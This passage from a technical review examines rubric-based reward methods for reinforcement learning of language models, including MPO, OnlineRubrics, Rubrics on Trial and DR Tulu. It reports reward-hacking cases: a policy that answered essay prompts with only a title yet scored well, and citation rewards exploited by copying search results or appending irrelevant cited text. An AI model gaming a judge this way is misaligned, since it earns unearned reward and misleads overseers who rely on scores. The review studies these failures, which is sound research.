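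A finer rubric therefore helps only if its distinctions match differences in quality, and the argument gives no reason to think that the meta-model's distinctions do. Li and colleagues draw a related point from the literature, that a reward model can be accurate on a fixed set of answers without meaningfully separating the policy's current answers. *RubricEM* (2026) is more explicit about what such an argument has to assume. In that method, one model both solves tasks and learns to write rubric-based reflections on its attempts. The theorem about this loop depends on a stated alignment assumption and covers only a simplified objective, so it guarantees nothing about the training that the researchers actually ran.

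MPO also has no mechanism to keep the classes nested. If the meta-model drops a heading, essays that used to get different scores may tie. The number of possible scores in the printed rubrics also suggests that only the first rewrite made the grading finer. The initial prompt allows six scores, and the first rewrite allows 31, from 0 to 30. The fortieth also allows 31 if the judge keeps to the listed levels, because only even totals from 0 to 60 can occur.

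The experiments also depart from the formal argument, as the researchers acknowledge, by training on raw point totals instead of dividing by the maximum. They did this to preserve small differences. The longest final essay rubric they print has a maximum of 125 points, 25 times the original 5. If a training run also applies a fixed penalty when the policy moves away from its starting point, that penalty has less effect as the rewards grow. MPO and a fixed prompt may then differ in how freely the policy can change, as well as in the judge's prompt.

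### The essay experiment

The policy in every experiment was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that left plenty of room for improvement and fitted into the available memory. Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters served as judges and meta-models. The essay task had 26,013 training samples, from sources such as English proficiency exams and a Reddit forum for changing people's minds. Kim and colleagues trained the policy with PPO for one pass through the data and rewrote the rubric every 10 batches of 64 essays, for a total of 40 rewrites.

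GPT-4o, which supplied no reward during this training, then compared pairs of essays written for 4,096 test prompts. The researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, which rise when a model wins a comparison and fall when it loses. A model rated d points above another is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, which is 50% at equal ratings and about 64% with a 100-point lead.

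| What the judge read | 32B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|
| MPO, with a 72B meta-model | 1168 | 1244 |
| Initial prompt, fixed | 984 | 1111 |
| Expert rubric, fixed | 1084 | 706 |
| AutoPrompt rubric, fixed | 970 | 1050 |
| Untrained policy, for comparison | 794 | 889 |

Each column is a separate tournament with an average rating of 1000, so ratings are comparable only within a column. For example, the untrained policy is the same model in both columns, but its ratings differ by 95 points.

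MPO came first in both. With the 32B judge, it led the fixed initial prompt by 184 points, which corresponds to winning about 74% of comparisons. With the 72B judge, it led by 133 points, which corresponds to about 68%. Its closest rival was the expert rubric with the 32B judge, and MPO's rating implies a win rate of about 62% against it. That rubric came from an essay-scoring competition and was the most detailed of the fixed ones, with five headings, four of which had six levels each.

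AutoPrompt, a method that refines a prompt before training begins, was a weak baseline. The policy trained on its rubric did slightly worse than the one trained on the unrefined initial prompt. The rubric, which AutoPrompt produced with GPT-4o, reserves the top score for essays with a memorable voice, exceptional creativity and an engaging narrative. These are odd priorities for a task that consists largely of arguing for or against a claim.

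A separate tournament compared MPO with an "oracle" prompt that some of the researchers had revised by hand in an earlier project. Over more than 60 PPO runs with the same small policy, they had added rules against the exploits they saw and adjusted the prompt toward human grades. MPO was rated higher than the oracle prompt with both the 72B judge (1064 to 1003) and the 32B judge (1039 to 894). MPO had needed one training run and a few lines of starting text, so the result supports the claim that it saves manual prompt engineering.

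It gives weaker support to the claim that the evolved rubric is a better standard. The oracle prompt covers only three aspects of discourse: logical flow, hierarchical organisation, and the balance between points. But GPT-4o compared the essays for overall quality, so a rubric that also rewards evidence and argument has an advantage, whoever wrote it and whether or not it changed during training.

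In Kim and colleagues' ratings, a larger meta-model, which writes the rubrics, helped more than a larger judge, which applies them. Moving from a 32B to a 72B judge added 12 or 32 points, depending on the meta-model, while the same change of meta-model added 32 or 52. Yet they write that results improved mainly with the size of the judge and secondarily with the size of the meta-model. The gaps in the ratings may not be real, because the margins of error appear to come from repeating GPT-4o's comparisons, which leaves out variation between training runs.

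### The title-only collapse

The policy trained with the expert rubric and the 72B judge, rated 706, had stopped writing essays. It often answered with only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity: A Dilemma of Progress and Responsibility". The judge frequently gave these titles 4 or 5 out of 5, but GPT-4o preferred even the untrained model, rated 889. Two more runs with the same configuration and random seed also failed.

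The researchers take this as evidence that a fixed prompt leaves training open to reward hacking, and it is a clear example. However, the expert rubric already ends with a note that a very brief paper of two or three sentences may receive no more than 2 points. A title is even shorter, so the limit should have applied, but the judge did not apply it. Adding a criterion about length would therefore not have filled a gap in the rubric, though it might have made the rule harder to overlook.

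The collapse also depended on the pairing of rubric and judge. The same rubric with the smaller judge gave the best fixed-prompt result in its tournament. The essay experiments paired each of four fixed prompts with two judges, and only one of the eight combinations collapsed. Both combinations with the crude initial prompt avoided a collapse. The MPO runs did too, but one collapse among the fixed prompts is too few to estimate how much rewriting lowers the risk. A more informative test would start MPO from the expert rubric with the 72B judge and see whether the rewrites prevent the collapse, but Kim and colleagues don't report such a run.

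### Bills, moral verdicts and mathematics

One claim for MPO is that a single procedure can adapt the criteria to very different tasks. Kim and colleagues distinguish tasks that need breadth, where general criteria apply to many answers, from tasks that need depth, where the judge has to follow the reasoning in a particular answer. Essays are at the broad end, mathematics is at the deep end, and summaries and moral judgments are in between. For the three further tasks, the judge and the meta-model each had 32 billion parameters.

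**Summaries of legislation.** BillSum collects US Congressional and California bills with human-written summaries. The policy trained without seeing those summaries, and the judge scored the policy's attempts directly. The researchers then evaluated the policy with ROUGE, which measures how much the wording of a model's summary overlaps with the human one. MPO scored highest on every ROUGE variant reported. On ROUGE-1, which counts single words, it scored 48.00, against 45.97 for the fixed initial prompt and 45.92 for AutoPrompt. When GPT-4o compared the summaries, however, AutoPrompt won with a rating of 1149 to MPO's 1079.

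The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may favour a policy trained on a rubric that GPT-4o helped to write, and say that this needs testing. The essay results count somewhat against this explanation, because GPT-4o also helped write the AutoPrompt rubric for essays, yet ranked the resulting policy below MPO and below the fixed initial prompt. ROUGE is also an imperfect measure, since a summary can be accurate in different words from the reference. GPT-4o and ROUGE disagree about which policy summarises better, and no human comparison exists to settle the question.

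**Moral verdicts.** The ethics task used stories from *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020), a dataset of 32,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and members vote on who was in the wrong. During training, the judge scored only the quality of the policy's reasoning, without access to the community's verdict. The policy trained with MPO matched the community's right-or-wrong verdict on 68.60% of 4,736 test stories, compared with 63.79% for the fixed initial prompt, 58.68% for AutoPrompt and 33.80% for the untrained model.

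The gap of almost five points between MPO and the initial prompt is too large to blame on the choice of test stories. It is less clear that it reflects better moral reasoning, because the two verdicts are not equally common. Lourie and colleagues report the score of a baseline that ignores the story and relies only on how common each label is. Its macro-F1 on their test set was 0.161. With five labels, a constant answer that is correct for a share p of the stories has a macro-F1 of

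$$\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

and setting this to 0.161 gives a p of about 0.67. Always naming the other person as the one in the wrong would thus be correct for roughly 67% of those stories. The test set in the MPO experiment was larger and had only two verdicts, so its figure could differ, and it would be higher if stories in which nobody was wrong also count as "right". Either way, 68.60% is close to what a policy could reach by giving the same verdict every time.

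The untrained model's score suggests the same problem. Random guessing would get about half of two-way verdicts right, so a model at 33.80% must have either often failed to give a usable verdict or heavily favored the rarer one. Training could raise its accuracy substantially just by correcting either fault. The paper does not report how often each trained policy answered "right", which would settle the question.

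**Mathematics.** MATH is a set of competition problems for high-school students. The researchers sorted the problems into 21 groups by subject and similarity and kept a separate evaluation prompt for each group. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. In the rest, the judge wrote a plan for grading the problem and then assessed the reasoning. The untrained policy solved 17.90% of the test problems. Training with the fixed initial prompt raised this to 48.77%, AutoPrompt to 49.29% and MPO to 50.38%.

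Nearly all of the improvement came from training with this kind of grading. Rewriting the prompts added 1.6 percentage points. MPO's lead over AutoPrompt is 55 problems out of 5,056, which could plausibly be due to chance. Kim and colleagues argue that the gain was small because whether a proof or calculation works depends on its particular steps, and general advice drawn from a few sampled answers contains little about those steps. Access to the correct answers probably also matters, since it leaves less for a better prompt to improve.

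### Drift from the original instructions

The MPO meta-model is given the task description at every rewrite as a fixed reference, but otherwise it works from the latest rubric, which is mostly its own earlier output. Nobody approves the changes. The printed rubrics differ from the starting text in several ways.

The essay prompt began with an instruction to focus on discourse, meaning how the parts of a text connect. In the fortieth rewrite of the 32B run, structure and coherence account for 10 of 60 points. In the longest final rubric, the two headings that mention coherence account for 25 of 125 points. That rubric also awards 10 points for historical and contextual analysis, whatever the topic. The initial prompt covered stories as well as essays, but the final rubrics are little help in judging a story, because it has no claim to defend and no counterarguments to refute.

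This is a failure for a developer who cared about discourse, but it may have helped MPO in the evaluation. GPT-4o judged overall quality, so a rubric that moved from discourse toward argument and evidence also moved closer to GPT-4o's standard. Higher ratings could therefore reflect both better essays and a departure from the instructions.

Details from single examples also became general criteria. The final rubric for legislation gives a summary full marks for faithfulness if it mentions, among other things, a ban on certifying election results before provisional ballots have been counted, which can only have come from one bill. One of the final mathematics prompts refers to a student's use of similar triangles in a numbered evaluation case, which the judge cannot look up when it grades a different problem. Much of that prompt explains how to write encouraging and detailed feedback, but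 the policy learns only from the score and never reads the feedback.

The ethics rubric drifted in a way that could directly affect training. In the first rewrite, the examples all concern a girlfriend's reaction to shrimp that nobody had defrosted, and every example, from the best level to the worst, ends with the verdict "wrong". By the twentieth and last rewrite, the examples concern someone who declines to use a GPS app, and all of them end with "right". The verdict has also spread into the descriptions of the levels, which require a verdict inside the proper tags and then show "right" in those tags. A judge could easily take this to mean that "right" is the required answer. If it did, the policy would learn to answer "right", which is probably the more common verdict in the dataset, and its accuracy would rise without any change in its reasoning. The published results don't show whether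 this happened.

GPT-4o's ratings can miss this kind of narrowing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a training run, with a policy and a judge of 4 billion parameters each, in which the policy reached a high Elo rating from a separate evaluator even though 94% of its answers began with the same line. An evaluator that sees only two answers at a time cannot detect repetition across the whole set.

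Later methods try to tie the changing standard to something outside the rubric writer's judgment. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) updates the reward model's weights during training, but only on data that pass a check for consistency with the task's outcome, so it requires tasks whose outcomes can be checked. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* trains the rubric writer itself, rewarding it when its criteria lead a frozen judge to rank a pair of answers correctly. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, by Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, is more conservative. It adjusts how much each criterion counts for the current policy and leaves the target of the evaluation unchanged. This prevents the wording from drifting, but reweighting has its own risks, as the increase in false credit under POW3R showed.

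### The final rubric as a fixed rubric

MPO's ratings reflect both a longer, more detailed rubric and the changes made to it during training. One additional run per judge could separate these effects by training the untrained policy again with the final rubric fixed throughout. If the resulting policy matched the MPO policy, the benefit would come from the final rubric's text, while a worse result would mean that changing the rubric during training had also contributed. The paper reports no such run, and no independent group seems to have published a replication of MPO.

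Kim and colleagues think detailed criteria are too demanding for a policy that still writes poorly, which is a reason to expect the fixed version to do worse. They also took essays that one MPO policy had written at different stages of training and had them re-scored with seven versions of the rubric, from the initial prompt to the fortieth rewrite. Later versions of the rubric gave lower scores, but average scores generally rose for essays from later in training, so they could apparently reflect the policy's progress even under a demanding rubric. This makes the fixed version look promising, but the experiment is still needed because training requires a rubric that can also separate one early essay from another, and average scores don't show whether it could.

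The slow pace of the later rewrites suggests a second test, which would freeze the rubric after the first 10 of the 40 rewrites. If the results were just as good, most of MPO's rewriting would be unnecessary, though MPO could still be useful for writing a rubric from a sample of a policy's real mistakes. The question is still open for MPO, although Li and colleagues later compared evolving rewards with comprehensive fixed ones for their own method, EvoRS.

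## Drawing new criteria from comparisons with a reference model (OnlineRubrics)

Meta Policy Optimization uses one rubric for a whole task, and its meta-model critiques one answer at a time. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a separate rubric for each prompt. Its method, OnlineRubrics, keeps the existing criteria unchanged and adds new ones, which a language model finds by comparing two answers to the same prompt. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, found that models identify useful criteria more easily from a pair of answers than from a single one.

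### How a difference becomes a criterion

For each prompt in a training batch, the current policy and a control model each write eight answers. Another language model, the extractor, reads one answer from each along with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into criteria. It is instructed to base every criterion on something in one of the two answers and to look for answers that satisfy the rubric's wording but not its intent. After eight comparisons, a further model call merges overlapping criteria. The judge then scores the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

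The control model is either the untrained policy or the policy from the previous training step. The previous step's policy has nearly the same weights as the current one, so the extractor is in effect comparing two attempts by the same model. That could suit GRPO, which learns only from differences between answers in the same group.

The extractor also gives each new criterion a positive whole-number weight that reflects its importance relative to the existing criteria. When the merging step joins criteria, it combines their weights. Because the new weights are always positive, the new criteria can only reward avoiding bad behaviour, whereas human experts could also write penalties. The score is divided by the total positive weight, so each added criterion makes the older ones count for less.

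The published algorithm starts with an empty list of new criteria at every step, so each list is used for only one update. Training makes three passes through the data, so each prompt gets three separate lists. However, Rezaei and colleagues also describe the rubrics as expanding over time, and *EvoRubrics* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, describes it similarly. If training followed the published algorithm, a loophole closed on one pass is open again on the next unless the extractor identifies it again.

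### What the new criteria ask for

In one of the paper's examples, about a test for carbon dioxide, the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds "This reaction is specific to CO2" gets the same score as one that adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Comparing the two answers could yield a criterion that rewards the useful addition or one that discourages the irrelevant one.

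A longer example asks for an economical way to make a certain hydrocarbon from glyoxal, and for the hazards involved. Experts had written 20 criteria. With the untrained policy as control, OnlineRubrics added 13 more, including these three, given here in paraphrase with the behaviour that their wording suggests:

| New criterion | Weight | Behaviour it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Justify each step by established chemistry and distinguish proven routes from speculative ones | 5 | Presenting doubtful reactions as if they were known to work |
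| Use one language throughout | 3 | Switching language partway through |
| Include only the necessary steps and directly relevant hazards | 3 | Padding the answer |

The extractor's instructions mention language switching as something that might confuse the judge, so the extractor did not have to discover the language problem itself.

Most of the other additions call for more content, such as purification, reaction monitoring, larger-scale production and the cost of particular steps, which conflicts with the criterion for brevity. When Rezaei and colleagues had a language model group the rubric changes by theme, the theme covering gaming accounted for 7.69% of samples. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria rewarding the presence of content led to long, less accurate answers, so a method that adds many more such criteria could make that problem worse.

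Some additions also overlap with the experts' rubric. The experts gave 5 points for starting from glyoxal. A new criterion gives 4 points for starting from glyoxal or from another material that the answer justifies well. The merging prompt covers only the new candidates, so this step doesn't check them against the original rubric a second time.

In this example, the experts' positive weights total 51 and the new ones add 43, so the experts' 10-point penalty for a geometrically impossible molecule falls from 0.20 to 0.11 of the maximum score. GRPO then rescales the rewards within each group, but the penalty still shares its influence on the update with 13 more criteria.

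### Why missing criteria distort the gradient

Rezaei and colleagues motivate the method with a bound on the error that missing criteria cause. They assume that the true quality of an answer o to a prompt x is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria. The rubric contains the explicit part of that list, E, and misses the implicit part, I:

$$U(x,o)=w_E^\top f_E(x,o)+w_I^\top f_I(x,o),\qquad R(x,o)=w_E^\top f_E(x,o)$$

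Each f is a list of ones and zeros for criteria met and not met, and each w holds their weights. Training follows a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's weights, which is the average of ∇log π(o|x) multiplied by the reward. Let g_U be the gradient under the true reward and g_R the gradient under the rubric. Then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le\sqrt{\mathbb E\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(w_I^\top f_I)}\le\sqrt{\mathbb E\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

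where ‖w_I‖₁ is the total size of the missing weights. To reach the middle expression, the proof subtracts the average of the missing score, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last step holds because each criterion contributes either its full weight or nothing.

The paper states the result with the final expression, but the middle one gives a better reason to look at the policy's current answers. If all of the answers to a prompt meet a missing criterion, or all of them fail it, leaving it out does not distort the gradient for that prompt. The omission starts to matter when the answers differ on that criterion, which may happen only partway through training.

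A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error. Suppose a rubric omits two criteria of weight 1, one for detail and one for brevity, and every answer meets exactly one of them. The missing part of the reward is always 1, so the gradient is correct without either criterion. Adding only the detail criterion cuts ‖w_I‖₁ from 2 to 1, but training then pushes the policy toward detail, even though replacing brevity with detail does not change the true reward.

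The argument also assumes that each added criterion belongs on the true list, has its true weight and gets a correct verdict from the judge. If the extractor adds a criterion that does not belong, the bound grows by that criterion's weight, by the same derivation. Adding a valid criterion of weight 3 and a spurious one of weight 4 therefore loosens the bound overall. Rezaei and colleagues claim only to take a step toward tightening the bound, not to recover the full list.

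The proposition would support a complete rubric written before training just as much as criteria added during it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a seemingly stronger result that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, some true reward exists that those criteria do not predict at all. This also holds for the set of criteria after each revision, so it is not by itself an argument for revising them.

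### Results against fixed rubrics

The experiments used two sets of prompts with human-written rubrics. The general set had 1,500 training prompts from real users, with about 10 criteria each. The expert set had 1,864 prompts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with about 18 criteria each. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the judge was GPT-4.1-mini and the extractor was o3-mini. OnlineRubrics adds nine model calls per prompt, eight to compare answers and one to merge criteria, which comes to about 40,000 calls over three passes through the general set.

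The fixed alternatives included the human rubrics alone, rubrics written by o3-mini, and the human rubrics plus a list of requirements that was the same for every prompt. In another comparison, single-answer extraction, the extractor received one answer from the untrained policy instead of a pair.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Expert prompts | GPQA-Diamond |
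|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 34.5 |
| Model-written rubrics | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 46.4 | 36.6 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 36.2 |
| Human rubrics + universal requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 36.6 |
| Human rubrics + single-answer extraction | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 57.1 | 33.6 |
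| OnlineRubrics, untrained control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous-step control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test general instruction-following. The columns for these two benchmarks and for expert prompts show win rates in percent, while the GPQA-Diamond column shows accuracy. For the expert prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of answers, and the researchers counted a win only if it chose the same answer after their order was swapped.

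OnlineRubrics has its largest lead over the human rubrics, 9.2 points, on the expert prompts. Its largest lead on a public benchmark is 8.6 points, on AlpacaEval, but adjusting for length removes much of it. After the adjustment, OnlineRubrics leads the human rubrics by 2.4 or 3.5 points, depending on the control model, and the universal requirements, which never change, lead them by 2.3. The universal requirements do less well than OnlineRubrics on Arena-Hard and the expert prompts, so criteria specific to the prompt probably add some value beyond a good generic list.

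Rezaei and colleagues also scored new answers on held-out human rubrics with no added criteria, which avoids the changing criteria that made the MPO curves hard to interpret. Compared with training on fixed human rubrics, the previous-step version raised the score from 61.0 to 63.2 on general prompts and from 39.2 to 41.5 on expert ones. However, the judge used in training also graded these answers, so any that exploit its weaknesses could score higher here too. The gains were at most 1.9 points on GPQA-Diamond and 0.6 points on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test. The researchers report no repeated training runs, and differences this small could easily change in another run.

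The paper presents single-answer extraction as a test of whether comparing answers helps. It did worse than both versions of OnlineRubrics on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, although its 57.1% win rate on expert prompts was slightly above the previous-step version's 56.5%. But the extractor is given single answers instead of pairs, and none come from the current policy, so the result can't separate the benefit of comparison from the benefit of updating. Comparing pairs of answers from the untrained policy once, then keeping the resulting criteria fixed throughout training, would separate them, but the paper doesn't include such a run.

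The paper also doesn't directly measure reward hacking. The extractor looks for exploits and some of its criteria address them, but the researchers don't count how often answers earned undeserved credit with and without the new criteria. Rezaei later co-wrote the study that re-scored policies with a panel of stronger judges, and the same procedure would work here.

### Testing a criterion before training

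OnlineRubrics uses a criterion as soon as the extractor writes it and the merging step keeps it. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead tests each proposed criterion before training begins. Starting from a single query and an empty rubric, a language model proposes adding a criterion or splitting an existing one. The method then generates two pairs of answers to decide whether to accept the proposal.

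Each proposed criterion is tested on two pairs of answers. For the first pair, a model takes a good answer that meets the criterion and edits it as little as possible so that it no longer does. For the second, the model writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then edits it to comply. The criterion is added to the rubric only if a model that compares the answers, seeing the query but not the rubric, prefers the compliant answer in both pairs.

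The researchers illustrate why both are necessary with a multiple-choice question about which number is prime. The proposed criterion requires an answer to check the options in at least two separate steps. Removing the steps from a good answer leaves only "Answer: (C)", which is worse, so the first pair favours the criterion. But a good answer written without two steps can say that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting that explanation in two does not improve it, so the second pair is a tie and the method rejects the criterion.

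Comparing answers written to satisfy rubrics is a more reliable way to detect harmful criteria than reading the rubrics alone. Yang, Pan and colleagues took 200 rubrics from each of three benchmarks and had a model add one plausible but harmful criterion to each. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the texts of the original and altered rubrics, it identified the better one in 72%, 40% and 38% of cases. When it compared answers written to satisfy them, the figures were 84%, 91% and 73%. Guessing would score 50%, with half credit for ties, so on two benchmarks the model tended to prefer the harmful version when it saw only the text. This is a concern for MPO, which accepts rewrites without testing them, and to a lesser extent for OnlineRubrics, whose extractor sees real answers.

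The formal argument for testing criteria this way assumes that training produces a policy which always satisfies the rubric and otherwise stays as close as possible to the starting policy. Such a policy is the same as the starting policy with all non-compliant answers removed. Its expected quality under a rubric r is therefore

$$\mu(r)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[g(x,y)\mid y\text{ satisfies }r\big]$$

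where π is the starting policy and g an independent measure of quality. Under this assumption, comparing compliant answers ranks rubrics in the same order as training a policy on each. A second theorem relaxes the requirement of full compliance, with extra conditions.

The theorem excludes answers that fool the judge, but real training can find them. The experiments also differ from the theorem's setting because DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the test answers, while the trained policies were much smaller Qwen models. A criterion that improves the larger model's answers may not address the smaller models' mistakes.

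### How far a rubric can get without current answers

The fixed rubrics still worked well. Yang, Pan and colleagues trained policies with GRPO on about 2,000 user queries. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also used in the OnlineRubrics experiments, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 29.1% to 38.5%. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt gave 31.9%. The strongest competing method, from *Chasing the Tail* (2025), reached 35.7% by building rubrics from high-quality answers that need not come from the policy. The advantage was much smaller on Qwen3-4B, where the fixed rubrics reached 43.95% and the best alternative 43.86%.

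OnlineRubrics raised the same measure from 28.2% to at most 31.5%. The two studies used different training queries and evaluation settings, and neither tested the other's method, so the comparison doesn't show that fixed rubrics are better. It does show that gains of the size Rezaei and colleagues report are possible without drawing new criteria from the policy's answers during training.

A rubric written in advance is still likely to miss some faults. Nothing in the glyoxal question suggests that an answer might change language halfway through, and a strong model writing test answers would rarely do so. Tricks that the policy learns only later in training are similarly hard to anticipate. The two methods could be combined by drawing proposed criteria from the policy's current answers, as OnlineRubrics does, and accepting only those that pass the test in *Rubrics on Trial*.

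Two later experiments come closer to isolating the effect of updating. *RARE* (2026) took a policy at its first accepted rubric revision and trained two copies for 20 more steps, one with the old rubric and one with the new. The copy with the new rubric scored 0.12 points higher after 5 steps and 0.79 points higher after 20. The copies shared their starting weights and data order, so the revision probably caused the difference, but the new rubric might also have worked better if it had been used from the start of training.

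*MetaRubric* tests that possibility by training again from the start with the final rubric fixed, a run the MPO paper lacks. On the hard part of HealthBench, accuracy rose from a baseline of 8.83 to 9.04 with the final rubric and to 13.02 with the full method, so the final rubric recovered only 5.0% of the gain. On a benchmark of dental X-rays, it recovered 20.7%. This is the strongest evidence here that the sequence of rubric changes matters, not just the final text. But the final rubric is a hard one to start training with, because its last revisions respond to the errors of a policy that has already learned a good deal. A fixed rubric built for the starting policy would be a stronger comparison for the full method.

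## Adding and discarding criteria for research reports (DR Tulu)

The models that write criteria in OnlineRubrics and *Rubrics on Trial* rely on what they learned in training. This is a problem when the policy is a deep research agent, which runs a series of searches and then writes a long report with citations, because a good report may need facts that are too recent or too obscure for any model to have learned. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, therefore give search results to the model that writes the criteria. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER), adds criteria during training and discards those that no longer distinguish between the policy's answers. They used it to train DR Tulu-8B, an open research agent with 8 billion parameters. The work appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026 as *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics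 for Deep Research*.

### Criteria from searches and from the policy's own reports

Before training, the researchers search the web or a database of scientific papers for each question. A language model, the rubric writer, reads the results and writes the initial criteria, tying each to supporting passages. These criteria apply throughout the run. About 5,000 of the training questions got their initial criteria this way. Another 4,000 came from the dataset of Gunjal and colleagues, and the researchers kept that dataset's existing rubrics as the initial criteria.

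During training, the policy writes eight reports for each question in a batch. The rubric writer reads all eight, the search results used to write them and the current criteria, then adds new criteria. A positive criterion rewards a strength or a relevant fact that the current criteria leave out. A negative criterion penalises a fault found in the reports.

The judge gives a report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. As in OnlineRubrics, the report's score is the weighted sum of these values divided by the total positive weight. Criteria that describe faults can have negative weights, so a report with enough faults can score below zero. The judge applies new criteria immediately, to the same eight reports that prompted them. GRPO then updates the policy.

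The researchers added smaller rewards for correct formatting, using search, and citing sources that support the report's claims. A policy can exploit the citation reward by copying search results word for word, because a copied sentence always matches its source, or by appending irrelevant but well-cited statements to a finished report. Shao and colleagues give both as examples of behaviour that negative criteria can suppress.

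### What the rubric writer knows that the policy did not

Each report draws only on the searches made in its own rollout, while the rubric writer reads the results of all eight rollouts. Suppose the question is about the safety of a drug, and only the third rollout finds a trial that ended early because of side effects. The other seven reports can't mention the trial, but the rubric writer can compare all eight rollouts and add a criterion that a report should mention it.

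The third report then scores higher than the others on that criterion. If this raises its total above the group's average, training makes both the successful search query and the sentence about the trial more likely. The policy is not trained to produce the text that the search tools returned, since it did not write that text.

The criterion also gives evidence to the judge, which reads only the final report. The judge only has to check whether the report mentions that the trial ended early, not whether it really did. Shao and colleagues describe this as giving the judge privileged information, and suggest it as an alternative to making judges reason for longer.

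They tested whether access to search makes criteria more concrete. They call a criterion assertive if it names specific content, such as two particular benchmarks that a report should mention, and descriptive if it gives only a general instruction, such as "discuss benchmarks". A report can satisfy a descriptive criterion with a superficial remark or an invented fact. Only 22% of criteria written without search were assertive, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of those added during training. A language model classified the criteria and checked the assertive ones for accuracy. It rated as factual 94% of the assertive criteria written without search, 97% of the initial search-based ones and all of those added during training.

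Pooling the searches helps only if at least one rollout finds the relevant fact. If all eight miss it and the initial criteria don't mention it, the rubric writer can add it only from its own knowledge. The search results can also be wrong. If one rollout finds a false claim and the rubric writer bases a criterion on it, that criterion will penalise reports that omit the claim.

Another weakness of the initial criteria is that the rubric writer is told to combine several precise requirements in each one. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak judge often gave credit for such criteria without checking every part. DR Tulu's judge was a different small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and could give half marks, which may reduce the problem.

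### Which criteria stay in the buffer

Without a limit, the list of criteria would keep growing, and so would the cost of judging. RLER therefore keeps the added criteria for each question in a buffer, which held up to five in the main run. After scoring a group of G reports, the method calculates the standard deviation of each added criterion's scores:

$$\sigma_k=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(s_{ki}-\bar s_k\big)^2}$$

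where s_ki is the score of report i on criterion k and s̄_k is the average over the group. It removes criteria with a deviation of zero, ranks the rest and keeps those with the highest. The initial criteria are exempt from this rule.

Take a buffer with room for two criteria and a group of four reports on the drug question. The criteria here are invented:

| Criterion | Scores of the four reports | Standard deviation | Outcome |
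|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a source for every figure | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Removed |
| Compares the drug with the standard treatment | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Contains no irrelevant computer code | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.43 | Kept |
| Explains why the trials disagree | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.22 | Removed |

All four reports meet the criterion about sources, so removing it means less judging and loses no training signal from them. Removing the criterion about disagreeing trials does lose some signal, because only the third report explains the disagreement properly. The judge gave the others half marks, which makes the difference look small. If it had given them 0, the standard deviation would have been 0.43, the same as for the criterion about code.

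A high deviation means that reports score differently on a criterion, but the higher-scoring reports aren't necessarily better. If the second criterion had required a bulleted summary, and the same two reports had included one, its deviation would still have been 0.50 and it would have kept its place.

The rule can even favour criteria that the judge applies inconsistently. If the judge gave each of eight reports a 0 or a 1 at random, the standard deviation of its scores would be about 0.46 on average. A sound criterion that only one of the eight reports meets, such as the one about the trial that ended early, has a standard deviation of 0.33, so the random one would outrank it about 93% of the time. Rewarding a discovery that a single rollout made is one of the method's main attractions, but the buffer ranks such criteria low. Yang and colleagues found a related problem in their experiments,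 where giving more weight to criteria that separated the answers increased false credit.

Criteria also leave the buffer once every report meets them. For example, when every report gives a source for every figure, the criterion requiring this has a deviation of zero and is removed. A later report without sources then loses nothing under the added criteria. If some reports stop giving sources, the rubric writer can write the criterion again, but perhaps not until the question next comes up. The main run used 32 of roughly 9,000 questions per step, so each question came up only about once every 280 steps. In the meantime, other questions' buffers may still penalise a general fault such as missing sources, but not an error specific to one question.

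Something similar happened with the separate citation reward, which the researchers switched off after 650 steps because it had levelled off and its many calls to outside services slowed training. To test this, they continued training from the same checkpoint with and without the reward. At step 1,300, the policy trained without it did slightly better, averaging 61.2 on the four main benchmarks against 60.6. In the full run, however, citation quality later fell, and they turned the reward back on from step 3,350 until the end at step 4,000. There was no control run to establish whether removing the reward caused the decline, but a 650-step comparison may be too short to detect the harm from dropping a requirement.

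### A study on a single question

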